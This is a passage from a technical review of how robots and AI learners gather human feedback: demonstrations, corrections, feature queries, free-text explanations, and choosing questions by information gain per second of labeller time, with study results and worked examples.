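Imitating a person's corrections works well if they are nearly perfect, but the researchers found that they usually aren't. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, and the researchers estimated how many steps from the goal each action left the robot. On average, a correcting action left it 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. Corrections may be harder than demonstrations because the person has to start from the awkward position the robot has reached.

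Interventions also came at different times than in many simulations. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. A program that treats only the last step before an intervention as the mistake may therefore pick the wrong step.

Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions for what the robot should try, and adds a reward bonus to the person's actions. Reinforcement learning also credits the steps that lead to a reward, so a simple bonus would teach the robot to value the mistakes that make people intervene. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of future reward, one with the bonus and one without, and using the one without to value what follows an action. The bonus then applies only to the person's own actions, and its influence fades as interventions become rarer.

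In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 interventions during training. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never completed the task, even after 36 interventions.

The control device also affects how often people have to intervene. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained an arm on four industrial insertion tasks, such as fitting a memory module into a computer. With the same motor controller, guiding the arm by hand required 34–64% fewer interventions than using a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists. The first 20 demonstrations took about two and a half to three minutes by hand and between three and four minutes with the SpaceMouse. Final success rates were similar. The researchers repeated only the memory task. A single trained operator did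 all the work, so the study cannot show how much novices would benefit.

Novices may also misjudge when and how to help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Novices and intermediate operators often sent the robot to badly chosen points, causing unnecessary detours.

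Helping too often can also stop a robot from finding its own solution. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the first three to five attempts, then leave the robot room to explore, and give another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. The paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow this routine strictly.

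Counting interventions understates how much of the operator's time they take. In the backpack task, the operator controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL, but also had to watch the rest and put the bottle and backpack back after each attempt. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that most systems rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that this constant monitoring limits how long training can last, because operators get tired and cost money.

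Some newer systems use another model to make part of the corrections. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to detect when a robot isn't making progress and steer it back to a more promising position. People had to intervene 57% less often than with earlier methods, and the average success rate rose by 8.6%.

### Telling people what to demonstrate

Demonstrators can neglect something they care about because they have too much to think about at once. Someone who guides a robot carrying coffee may keep the mug upright but move it past a laptop at varying distances. The demonstration doesn't show whether they don't care how close the mug gets to the laptop or weren't paying attention to it.

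*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

The researchers tested the request on 12 people with moderate experience with robots, who guided a robot arm by hand. Everyone knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In one condition, the robot named the feature it was unsure about. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, and in a third it only asked for demonstrations. The researchers chose the feature, so the robot always named the right one.

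The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. In that case, the quality of the resulting behaviour rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.016 after a performance and by 0.018 after a plain request. The difference was statistically significant but small.

Much of the benefit came from how the program interpreted the new demonstrations. When people concentrated on the laptop, they became less consistent about other features, such as the mug's tilt. A program that gives every part of the demonstration equal weight may infer that tilt doesn't matter much. The researchers gave each feature its own rationality coefficient β, high for the feature the robot named and low for the rest. For the earlier demonstrations, they did the reverse. Without this adjustment, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the other requests did.

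When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But a designer could not justify the adjustment in the other two conditions, because the program would have no information about what people had been concentrating on. After watching the robot perform, participants often misidentified which feature it had got wrong.

Naming the feature did not make the work noticeably easier. Average NASA-TLX workload was 25.6 when people were told the feature, 28.1 with a plain request, and 28.3 when they watched the robot first, differences that could easily be due to chance. Five people preferred being told the feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the plain request. Some of those who preferred watching found it easier to correct a concrete path than to act on a description.

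### When to ask for a demonstration

Demonstrations are most useful at the start of training, when the agent's attempts are all too poor for choosing between them to help. They also suit tasks that people already know how to do and machines they can move directly, such as an arm guided by hand. One good demonstration is often enough to start with, and comparisons can then correct its faults. If the controls are difficult, more demonstrations may make the learner worse, as they did with Bıyık and colleagues' simulated arm.

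Interventions make sense later, when the robot can do most of the task but keeps failing at one point. They require someone who can watch throughout and take over competently, so they suit a trained operator better than a crowd of occasional helpers.

Judging is better when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. Nobody could have steered Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but the researchers could tell which of two attempts looked more like one. Humanoid robots are also so complex to control that *ROVE* (2026) assumes even corrections from human operators will vary in quality.

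Someone who can do a task may not do it well enough for an agent to learn it from demonstrations alone. The expert tester in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments lost at *Pong* by eight points on average and never won a recorded game. An agent that only imitated those games would probably not have become a strong player. An agent trained on both the demonstrations and simulated comparisons won by about 19 points.

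People may also want a machine to behave differently than they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did. Even flawless recordings of their driving would have taught the car a style they didn't want as passengers.

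## Do explanations and reasons repay the time they take?

When two landings differ in several ways, a designer can ask labellers why they chose the one they did. The labellers then have to work out their reason and put it into words, and they may get it wrong.

Suppose a passenger cares about exactly one of tilt, speed and engine noise, and could want either more or less of it. The learner starts with six equally likely possibilities. If the passenger never errs and prefers an upright, slow, quiet landing to a tilted, fast, noisy one, three remain, because they could want the landing upright, slow or quiet. To separate these with further comparisons, the learner has to trade the features off against each other, for example by offering an upright landing that is fast and noisy against a tilted one that is slow and quiet. If the passenger picks the upright landing, they care about tilt. Otherwise,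 the learner needs a third comparison to separate speed from noise. Asking the passenger which difference mattered most, which is called a feature query, settles the question right after the first comparison.

A feature query can still provide more information than a second comparison when labellers make some mistakes. If they name the right feature 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random, the query provides 0.66 bits. The second comparison provides 0.48 bits if they answer it correctly 90% of the time. Assuming both questions take equally long, the feature query is more informative than this comparison as long as labellers name the right feature more than about 73% of the time.

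### Asking which difference mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added feature queries to comparisons of simulated driving. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. They assumed that a labeller names feature i with this probability:

P(i) = exp(β·|wᵢ·dᵢ|) / Σ exp(β·|wⱼ·dⱼ|), where the sum runs over every feature j

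Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i and dᵢ is the difference between the two clips in that feature. Suppose tilt has a weight of 4 and two landings differ in tilt by 0.5, while speed has a weight of 1 and they differ in speed by 1. The landings are equally noisy. The products are 2, 1 and 0, so at β = 1 the labeller names tilt with probability 0.67, speed with 0.24 and noise with 0.09. The answer depends on the pair as well as the person, because someone who cares a lot about tilt has no reason to name it if both landings tilt equally.

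Ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query. The researchers learned a reward from each set and worked out how a car would drive under each reward in ten new situations. Participants preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time and said the extra questions were worth the work.

Twenty comparisons with feature queries require 40 answers, twice as many as comparisons alone, and the paper doesn't report how long either method took. The two methods also used different pairs. With feature queries, the program selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. In a pilot, β for the comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. Participants believed that naming a feature had made them better at comparing, but some of the improvement may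 have come from the choice of pairs.

Labellers should be able to say when they don't know their reason. In simulations with one true reward, adding an "I don't know" option raised the probability the learner assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to 0.8. The designer also has to describe every feature in terms labellers understand. This is easy for a feature like "distance to other cars" but often impossible for features a neural network learns by itself.

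### Learning from what people leave out

A labeller who mentions only tilt when explaining a choice also suggests that speed and noise mattered little. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such omissions as training data. When a labeller prefers landing A to landing B because of tilt, the method swaps the two landings' speeds, noise levels, or both, and assumes that the labeller would still prefer A. One answer then yields four labelled pairs, including the original. A is slower in two of them and faster in the other two, so speed no longer predicts which landing the labeller prefers. With four unmentioned features, one answer yields 16 pairs.

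If people leave out a feature that matters, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention, the swapped pairs train the reward model to ignore it. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, rather than assuming the feature never matters.

The method was tested on a game about choosing tasty mushrooms, which varied in six features, including colour, shape and smell. In simulations, combining descriptions with a preference on each feature produced a more accurate reward from fewer pairs than plain comparisons did. The gain was largest when only one feature affected the taste, presumably because the method could then swap the other five.

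The researchers repeated the test with 36 crowd workers in three groups of 12, with each person answering 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, another also stated a preference on each feature, and the third did both and also described in words what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

The group that compared mushrooms and judged each feature took significantly longer and was more frustrated than the group that only compared mushrooms. The group that did both tasks and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration over the comparison-only group. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that descriptions feel natural, but it is hard to see why adding a task would reduce the time needed. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups are a likelier explanation.

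The researchers also supplied the tastiness scores that participants worked from, so the experiment shows that people can describe a rule they are given, but not whether they can describe their own tastes.

### A minute for the judgement, five for the explanation

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long fuller explanations take. Thirty-two professional annotators judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless, or called them equal. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average. The spoken explanation took another 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, about as long as five more judgements.

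A language model predicted each person's judgements of new responses from one to eight of that person's earlier judgements, with or without these accounts. On average, the accounts raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33%. Logs of clicks and scrolling, which took the annotators no extra time, made the predictions worse.

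At first, extra judgements were a better use of time than explanations. Across all conditions, going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness. Going from four to eight added almost nothing, so explanations may be worth collecting once more judgements have stopped helping.

Given eight examples from a person, with that person's accounts of them, one model correctly predicted 58.1% of the person's harmlessness judgements, 9.9 percentage points more than with no examples. Eight accounts take about 40 minutes to record. In a separate check, He and colleagues found that their method was not significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer.

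### When words replace a second video

A short comment can save time if it replaces part of what a person is asked to review. In Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, ten people taught a robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. With one method they watched a single attempt and typed a suggestion, such as "move farther from the stove", and with the other they watched two attempts and chose the better one.

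The program represents the attempt and the suggestion as lists of numbers. Adding the two gives an imagined attempt that follows the suggestion, which the program records as better than the original. It also assumes that people suggest the change they want most. If someone suggests moving away from the stove, the program ranks that change above others they could have requested, such as moving faster.

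Typing a suggestion took 11.3% less time than making a comparison, presumably because participants had only one attempt by the robot to watch. They also gave higher ratings to the behaviour that the robot learned from suggestions. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time suggestions took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. However, more participants found comparisons convenient (eight) than suggestions (six). The 11.3% figure also excludes preparation time, during which the researchers recorded 321 robot movements and matched them with hundreds of sentences so that the program could connect words to motion.

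Letting people describe their preferences in words may save more effort when every answer is physically tiring. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* compared three ways for ten adults with paralysis to choose a kitchen robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and describing preferences freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The researchers stopped the third method, pairwise comparisons, after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41 of 153.

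Participants rated free speech or text as a lower workload than pairwise choices on every part of NASA-TLX. They also found speaking or typing less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than with the questionnaire, mainly because of one person who had just finished the exhausting pairwise comparisons.

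The comparison method was easy to beat because it asked about every possible pair. Answering all 153 at the participants' pace would have taken almost two hours, and a program that asked only about informative pairs would have needed fewer. The researchers also did not compare the robot behaviour that each method produced, so the study doesn't show that two more minutes of talking gave participants a better robot than the questionnaire did. The practical advantage of free speech is that nobody has to write a new questionnaire for each robot and task.

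### How the interpreter's mistakes get in

Free-form speech and text need an interpreter, now usually a language model. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 read people's descriptions of the flights they wanted, such as "more stops good, but long length of stops bad". GPT-4 marked only which of eight features mattered, but the method still learned more accurate rewards than from comparisons alone.

In pilot tests for the paralysis study, translating remarks directly into robot rules caused severe logical errors, so the researchers divided the work into steps. A language model first identified the physical or psychological need behind each remark. It then wrote default settings with exceptions and turned these into a series of yes/no questions for the robot to follow. It repeated the process ten times, and a second language model chose the version with the fewest logical faults.

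Two experts checked all 42 preferences the model had inferred and found that the final rules represented every one correctly. However, the second model checked only the logic of the rules, so if the first step misread a remark, the rules could be logical and still not match what the person meant. Better evidence comes from the participants and three occupational therapists, who reviewed the final rules and largely approved them. Speech recognition can also introduce errors, particularly for people with severe speech impairments, and the study included only people who could speak or type.

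Language models also fill in preferences that people never stated. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses typed corrections to change the list of features a robot takes into account. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the program adds distance from the laptop, extends this feature to all electronics, and removes irrelevant features, such as distance from a wooden bowl. Twelve people, five of them new to robots, rated this program better at understanding their intent than either a program that could only add features or one that could only remove them.

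The extension to all electronics relies on the language model's common sense, which the paper acknowledges fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone might worry about a borrowed laptop but not about the old phone beside it. Such errors make the inferred preferences more typical than the person's real ones, so collecting more remarks won't necessarily average them out. A better language model may misread fewer remarks, but it still has no information about a preference that the person never expressed. Designers can reduce the problem by showing people the inferred rule and letting them correct it.

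### Pointing at the problem or fixing it

Labellers can also mark a fault or repair it themselves. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers for feedback on screens designed by a language model. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four forms of feedback, so the study shows what each form yields in the same time.

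| Form | Items collected | Time per item | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two screens | 1,063 | 12 s | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 87 s | 57.3% |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 73 s | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 207 s | 76.1% |

What the paper calls "rankings" were choices between two screens. For a sketch, designers marked a box or point on the screen and attached a note. For an edit, they changed the screen in ordinary design software. A language model used the comments and sketches to revise the screen, and the program recorded the revision as better than the original. Sketches helped the model find the right part of the screen, but it had more trouble acting on broad comments, such as a request to improve the information hierarchy.

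To measure agreement, six researchers chose the better screen in each pair without knowing which one the designers' feedback favoured. The designers' choices matched the researchers' about half the time, the rate expected by chance. This doesn't show that the designers were careless, because they were choosing between two drafts that had both passed an automatic quality filter, whereas an edited screen was paired with the version whose faults the designer had just fixed.

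The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback and used it to improve the language model that generated the screens. In 405 blind comparisons, the model trained on sketches did best, followed by the one trained on edits. Training on comments or choices brought no improvement or made the results slightly worse. The 181 sketches were therefore more useful than the 1,063 choices that took the same time. Edits agreed better with the researchers' judgements than sketches did, but the designers produced only a third as many edits as sketches. The same six members of the research team judged the comparisons, so a test with outside users would be stronger evidence.

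These results may not apply to non-experts. The designers had from two to more than 30 years of experience and estimated that they spent a third of their working time on tasks like the edits. Someone without that experience might notice that a screen is confusing but not know how to fix it. Marking the confusing part takes less skill, so sketches may suit non-experts better than edits, but the study did not test this.

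### Do people know their own reasons?

People may give a reason that had little to do with their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

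Wu tested whether labellers would defend choices they had not made. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked why it was better. Four times per worker, the page showed the rejected response instead. Workers failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases. One worker had chosen a response that explained how the name "morning star" came from Venus. When the page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

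A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that a labeller had a settled preference. But the experiment doesn't show that reasons are useless. Some justifications fitted the response the worker had originally chosen, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed a swap without objecting. The workers also had to justify their choice without seeing both responses side by side. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests many of their preferences were already weak.

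Even an inaccurate account of a past choice can help a learner if it predicts future choices. In the driving experiment, participants judged the results by their own tastes, so feature queries would probably have made the learned driving worse if participants had entirely invented the features they named. The easier pairs complicate this argument, however. The spoken accounts that He and colleagues collected also improved predictions slightly, though the researchers acknowledge that the accounts may partly be rationalisations. The mushroom and coffee-robot experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers told participants which preferences to express.

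Reasons may be more reliable when they concern two options that people have just seen. Basu and colleagues report that people expect to want a self-driving car that drives as they do, but people may prefer one that drives more timidly. Asking why someone preferred one drive to another avoids relying on such general beliefs. Direct edits don't depend on reasons, because other people can judge whether the new version is better even if the designer can't explain why.

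A program can also check a stated reason against a later choice. If a passenger says they made the first comparison based on tilt, the program can ask them to choose between an upright, fast, noisy landing and a tilted, slow, quiet one. If the passenger's choices repeatedly contradict their reasons, the learner can lower β for their feature queries and rely more on their comparisons.

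## How can the learner choose questions that are worth their cost?

Before choosing a question, the learner can estimate how much each one would teach it and how long the person would take to answer. This helps it avoid questions like asking a passenger to compare two nearly identical landings, which takes the passenger several seconds and teaches the learner almost nothing.

The amount it expects to learn is the question's information gain:

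Information gain = H(reward) − Σ P(answer) · H(reward | answer), where the sum runs over every possible answer

Here H is the uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p·log₂ p over the candidate rewards. Dividing the gain by the expected cost of the answer, usually in seconds, gives the information rate. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. Keep a belief, which is a probability for every candidate reward.
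2. For each question it could ask, predict how likely each answer is under each candidate.
3. Work out the belief that would follow from each answer, and from that the question's information gain.
4. Divide the gain by the expected time.
5. Ask the question with the highest rate.
6. Update the belief with the answer and go back to step 2.

In the earlier example of a passenger who minds either tilt or speed, a comparison that labellers answer correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information. If it takes 8 seconds, that is 0.066 bits per second. Choosing the best of four landings might provide 0.7 bits but take 16 seconds, or 0.044 bits per second, so the learner asks for the comparison. After the answer, one possibility has a probability of 90%, and the same comparison would now provide only 0.21 bits.

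This procedure looks only one question ahead. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute in general.

### Fewer questions, but longer ones

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Labels*, 2026) compared questions by information rate on a classification task where a program learns whether words sound positive or negative. The program represents each word as a list of 300 numbers and looks for weights that make the weighted sum positive for positive words and negative for negative ones. Words with larger sums should sound more positive, so the exponential choice formula can predict which word in a list people will pick.

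In the simplest type of question, people label one word as positive or negative. In a selection question, they choose the most positive (or most negative) word in a list and also label it, since even the most positive word may be negative. In a ranking question, they order the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

| Question | Ceiling in bits | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
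|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.37 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Select from four words | 3 | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words | 6.9 | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Four words have 24 possible orders, and the boundary can go in five places, so a ranking has 120 possible answers and provides at most log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. The paper's table lists 4.3 bits, which does not follow from the paper's formula.

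Rankings reduce the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%. Selections need more than twice as many questions as rankings but take slightly less time.

The response times came from people, but the answers came from a simulation. In the timing study, 101 crowd workers selected from and ranked lists of two to eight words. The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of times, where k is the number of words:

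Selection: 4.01 + 0.63k seconds

Ranking: −0.32 + 4.41k seconds

The program simulated each answer by drawing a score for each word from a distribution based on people's earlier ratings, then selecting or ranking the words by those scores. The simulated labellers therefore disagreed about words as people do, but they didn't make the mistakes people make when they lose their place in a long list.

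Real people did make such slips, or at least failed more checks when ranking than when selecting. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check with two easy words, such as "amazing" and "rejection". This left 83 people for selections but only 63 for rankings. A project that discards over a third of its rankers' work still has to pay for their time, and the table does not include that cost.

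The figure of 4.37 seconds for a single label is also uncertain, because nobody in the timing study labelled single words. It matches the average of the two formulas at k = 1. If people could label a word in 2.5 seconds, 1,310 labels would take 55 minutes, and rankings would save no time.

Choosing words well helped with every form of question. With random words, the program needed more than 2,000 labels, about 700 selections or 315 rankings to reach the same accuracy. To choose a list, the program sampled many sets of weights that fitted the answers so far, then added one word at a time, favouring words that made the samples predict different answers. It avoided neutral words such as "table", whose labels are unpredictable mainly because people are unsure about them.

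### An optimum for one screen

Based on the fitted response times, the information rate of selections was highest for lists of three words. For rankings, it kept rising up to ten words, the longest list the researchers considered, and ranking ten words had the highest rate of any question. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by information rate reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. However, the estimate of 44 seconds for ranking ten words is an extrapolation, since participants never ranked more than eight.

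When the researchers changed the response-time formulas, the best question became a choice between just two words. A rule in *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) helps to explain this. A question that costs more than another is worth asking only if it multiplies the information gain by more than it multiplies the cost.

Ranking ten words takes 8.3 times as long as selecting from two, so it is worth the extra time only if it provides more than 8.3 times as much information. At most, ranking provides 25.3 bits and selecting provides 2, a ratio of 12.6. If a clumsier screen doubled the ranking time, ranking would need to provide 16.6 times as much information, which it probably could not. The best question for one interface may therefore be a poor choice for another, so designers need to time people on the screen that will be used to collect the feedback.

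How much a longer list adds also depends on labellers' accuracy. Longer lists provided more information in every case Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculated, but the extra words added little when people had trouble telling similar words apart.

A designer who hasn't timed each type of question can start with rough units of effort. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) counts a pairwise comparison as one unit and a ranking of k items as k units. By the word study's formulas, ranking four words takes 3.3 times as long as selecting from two, so four units would be a reasonable guess for that ranking.

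Burnat's program chooses between asking for a comparison and asking a richer question, which is how much one property of an option would have to change to make two options equally good. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which the richer question took only about 15% more time and effort than a comparison. By the rule above, it would need to provide at least that much more information to be worth asking.

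In simulations, the richer question made up 23% of the preference questions when both kinds had the same cost, and 10% when its cost was three times as high. When Burnat raised the richer question's cost after each use to imitate fatigue, the program asked fewer preference questions overall (70 instead of 159 at the highest fatigue level). These results show that the program adjusts its questions to the costs it is given, but they don't show that real fatigue follows the assumed pattern.

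### Why the most informative pair may be hard to answer

A learner that asks the question whose answer it can least predict may choose one that the person can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed only to between 20 and 30 mph. The car could split this range in half by asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. Both answers are equally likely, but the passenger can't feel the difference. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that under volume removal, an established method that favours unpredictable answers, a comparison of two identical clips scores as highly as any question can.

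Information gain avoids this problem because it can also be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

Information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the reward were known

For two identical clips, the answer is 1 bit uncertain whether or not the reward is known, so the information gain is zero. For the comparison between tilt and speed, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because someone with a known preference would answer fairly predictably, leaving only 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

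Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method per task, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions. Some of the researchers had introduced the information gain approach in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which cites evidence that difficult questions can frustrate users.

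Questions that compare nearly equal options also tend to take longer to answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people answer faster when their preference is strong. A close pair therefore yields less information per unit of time, because the answer is both less reliable and slower. The paper also uses response times as feedback. A quick answer suggests a strong preference, so its timing adds information without extra work for the labeller, while the timing of a slow answer adds little.

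Questions may get harder to answer as the learner improves. To tell two similar rewards apart, the learner needs a pair of clips that the rewards rank in opposite orders, and such clips must be nearly equal under both rewards. But Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found no sign of this in people's response times. People took about as long over lists from the first five questions as over lists from around the 200th or 1,000th, once the researchers accounted for list length (p = 0.90). The learner had 301 weights to learn, so it may still have had easy questions left after 1,000 answers.

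The formula also measures difficulty only by how close the options are in reward. It has no term for how confusing a clip is to watch.

### Changing the scene to get a better question

Programs often choose comparisons from existing recordings. If none of a delivery robot's recorded routes crosses grass, no choice between them can show whether the customer minds it driving on grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating new routes and changing the surroundings.

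The program samples possible rewards from its belief and keeps a varied set of them. It works out the best route under each reward, then calculates the information gain for every pair of routes and keeps the pair with the highest gain. It repeats this in different simulated surroundings, for example by turning a grass path into gravel or, with the lunar lander, by varying the wind. It then uses the pair with the highest gain across all the surroundings as its question.

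The researchers tested CRED with 25 people on two tasks. A robot had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics, and a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. For each task, participants answered six comparisons with CRED and six with each of two alternatives. One alternative compared random routes in randomly changed surroundings, and the other compared variations on the route that the program currently ranked highest. The table gives the median results.

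| Measure | CRED | Random routes | Variations on the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended reward, coffee (perfect = 1) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with the intended reward, delivery (perfect = 1) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED did significantly better than both alternatives on every measure, except that its lead over random routes in the coffee task could be due to chance. Participants followed goals they were given, so the study does not show how well CRED would learn people's own preferences.

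Random routes did much better with simulated labellers. In the delivery simulation, they were competitive with CRED, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and therefore varied more. People found these routes harder to interpret. A simulated labeller is given the exact features of every route, so a designer who tests questions only in simulation may choose ones that confuse people.

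### Telling people what to look at

A learner can also make a question easier by explaining what it needs to find out. Merker and colleagues' method for the coffee-carrying robot looks for features that people neglected in their demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* builds on this method but asks people for comparisons instead of more demonstrations.

The learner first corrects the belief it formed from the demonstrations. It keeps what it inferred about well-demonstrated features, such as the mug's tilt, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, such as distance from the laptop, and assumes that irrelevant objects hardly matter. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so questions about them have the highest information gain. The learner can also add a cue that names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it.

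In simulations, correcting the belief improved the learned behaviour over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. But if the correction wrongly marks a feature as neglected, the learner discards useful information.

The 12 participants in the user study answered ten comparisons on each of two tasks under four conditions: with and without the corrected belief, and with and without the cue. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers supplied the neglected feature, so the cue always named the right one.

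Cues made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload (p = 0.002 for both). Participants also understood the purpose of the questions better, but did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. Their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" with a cue, but another wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and a third liked balancing the features without help.

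The simulations suggest that this third participant's view has some merit. When people had neglected only one feature, cues helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. Answers based only on the distance from the laptop can't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. The paper suggests adding features to the cues as the learner resolves the first ones, but it doesn't test this with people.

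The comparisons were much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was smaller and could be due to chance (17.4 against 24.2, p = 0.2). With physical demand excluded, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so comparisons apparently saved people physical work but little mental work.

### When to stop asking

The learner can use the information rate to choose its next question, but some question always has the highest rate, even when none is worth asking. The DemPref method of Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtracts each question's cost from its information gain, with both in the same units, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its cost.

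Suppose each comparison between tilt and speed costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits. The first has an expected gain of 0.53 bits and the second 0.21, so both are worth asking. If the two answers agree, the learner is 99% sure of the passenger's preference and stops asking, because a third comparison has an expected gain of only 0.03 bits. If they disagree, the learner is back to 50%, and the next comparison again has an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

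The rule considers only the next question, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it doesn't make the learner stop when a series of further questions would be worthwhile. On average, a question provides no more information after other questions have been answered than before, so if even the best question isn't worth asking now, no series of questions would be.

They tested the rule with simulated users on four tasks, using a lower cost for pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They used 100 simulated users to set the general level of the cost and another 100 to test the rule. On average, the rule stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest.

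In practice, somebody has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit is worth. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a program that subtracts costs in this way when it chooses between actions such as asking for a preference and requesting a demonstration, and its researchers had to tune this exchange rate. The value of a bit also depends on what it is about. For example, learning whether a passenger minds noise is useless if every available landing is equally loud.

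Subtraction can also favour long questions when labellers' time is limited. In the earlier example, the comparison provided 0.53 bits in 8 seconds, and the choice among four landings provided 0.7 bits in 16. If the learner subtracts 0.01 bits for each second, the net gains are 0.45 and 0.54, so it would ask for the choice among four. But two comparisons would provide 0.74 bits in the same 16 seconds. A designer can avoid this problem by using bits per second to choose each question and net gain to decide when to stop.

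Both rules depend on how accurate the learner assumes people are. Suppose it assumes that labellers are right 99% of the time when they are really right 70% of the time. After one answer, it assigns a 99% probability to that answer being correct, and the expected information from another comparison is only 0.06 bits. If it needs at least 0.1 bits to ask again, it stops there, with a 30% chance of having learned the wrong preference.

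The learner also takes time to prepare each question, about 45 seconds in DemPref's user study. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating in advance how much more information each form of question provides than a label. These ratios stayed roughly constant during learning, so the program did not need to recalculate them after every answer.

### Asking only when progress stalls

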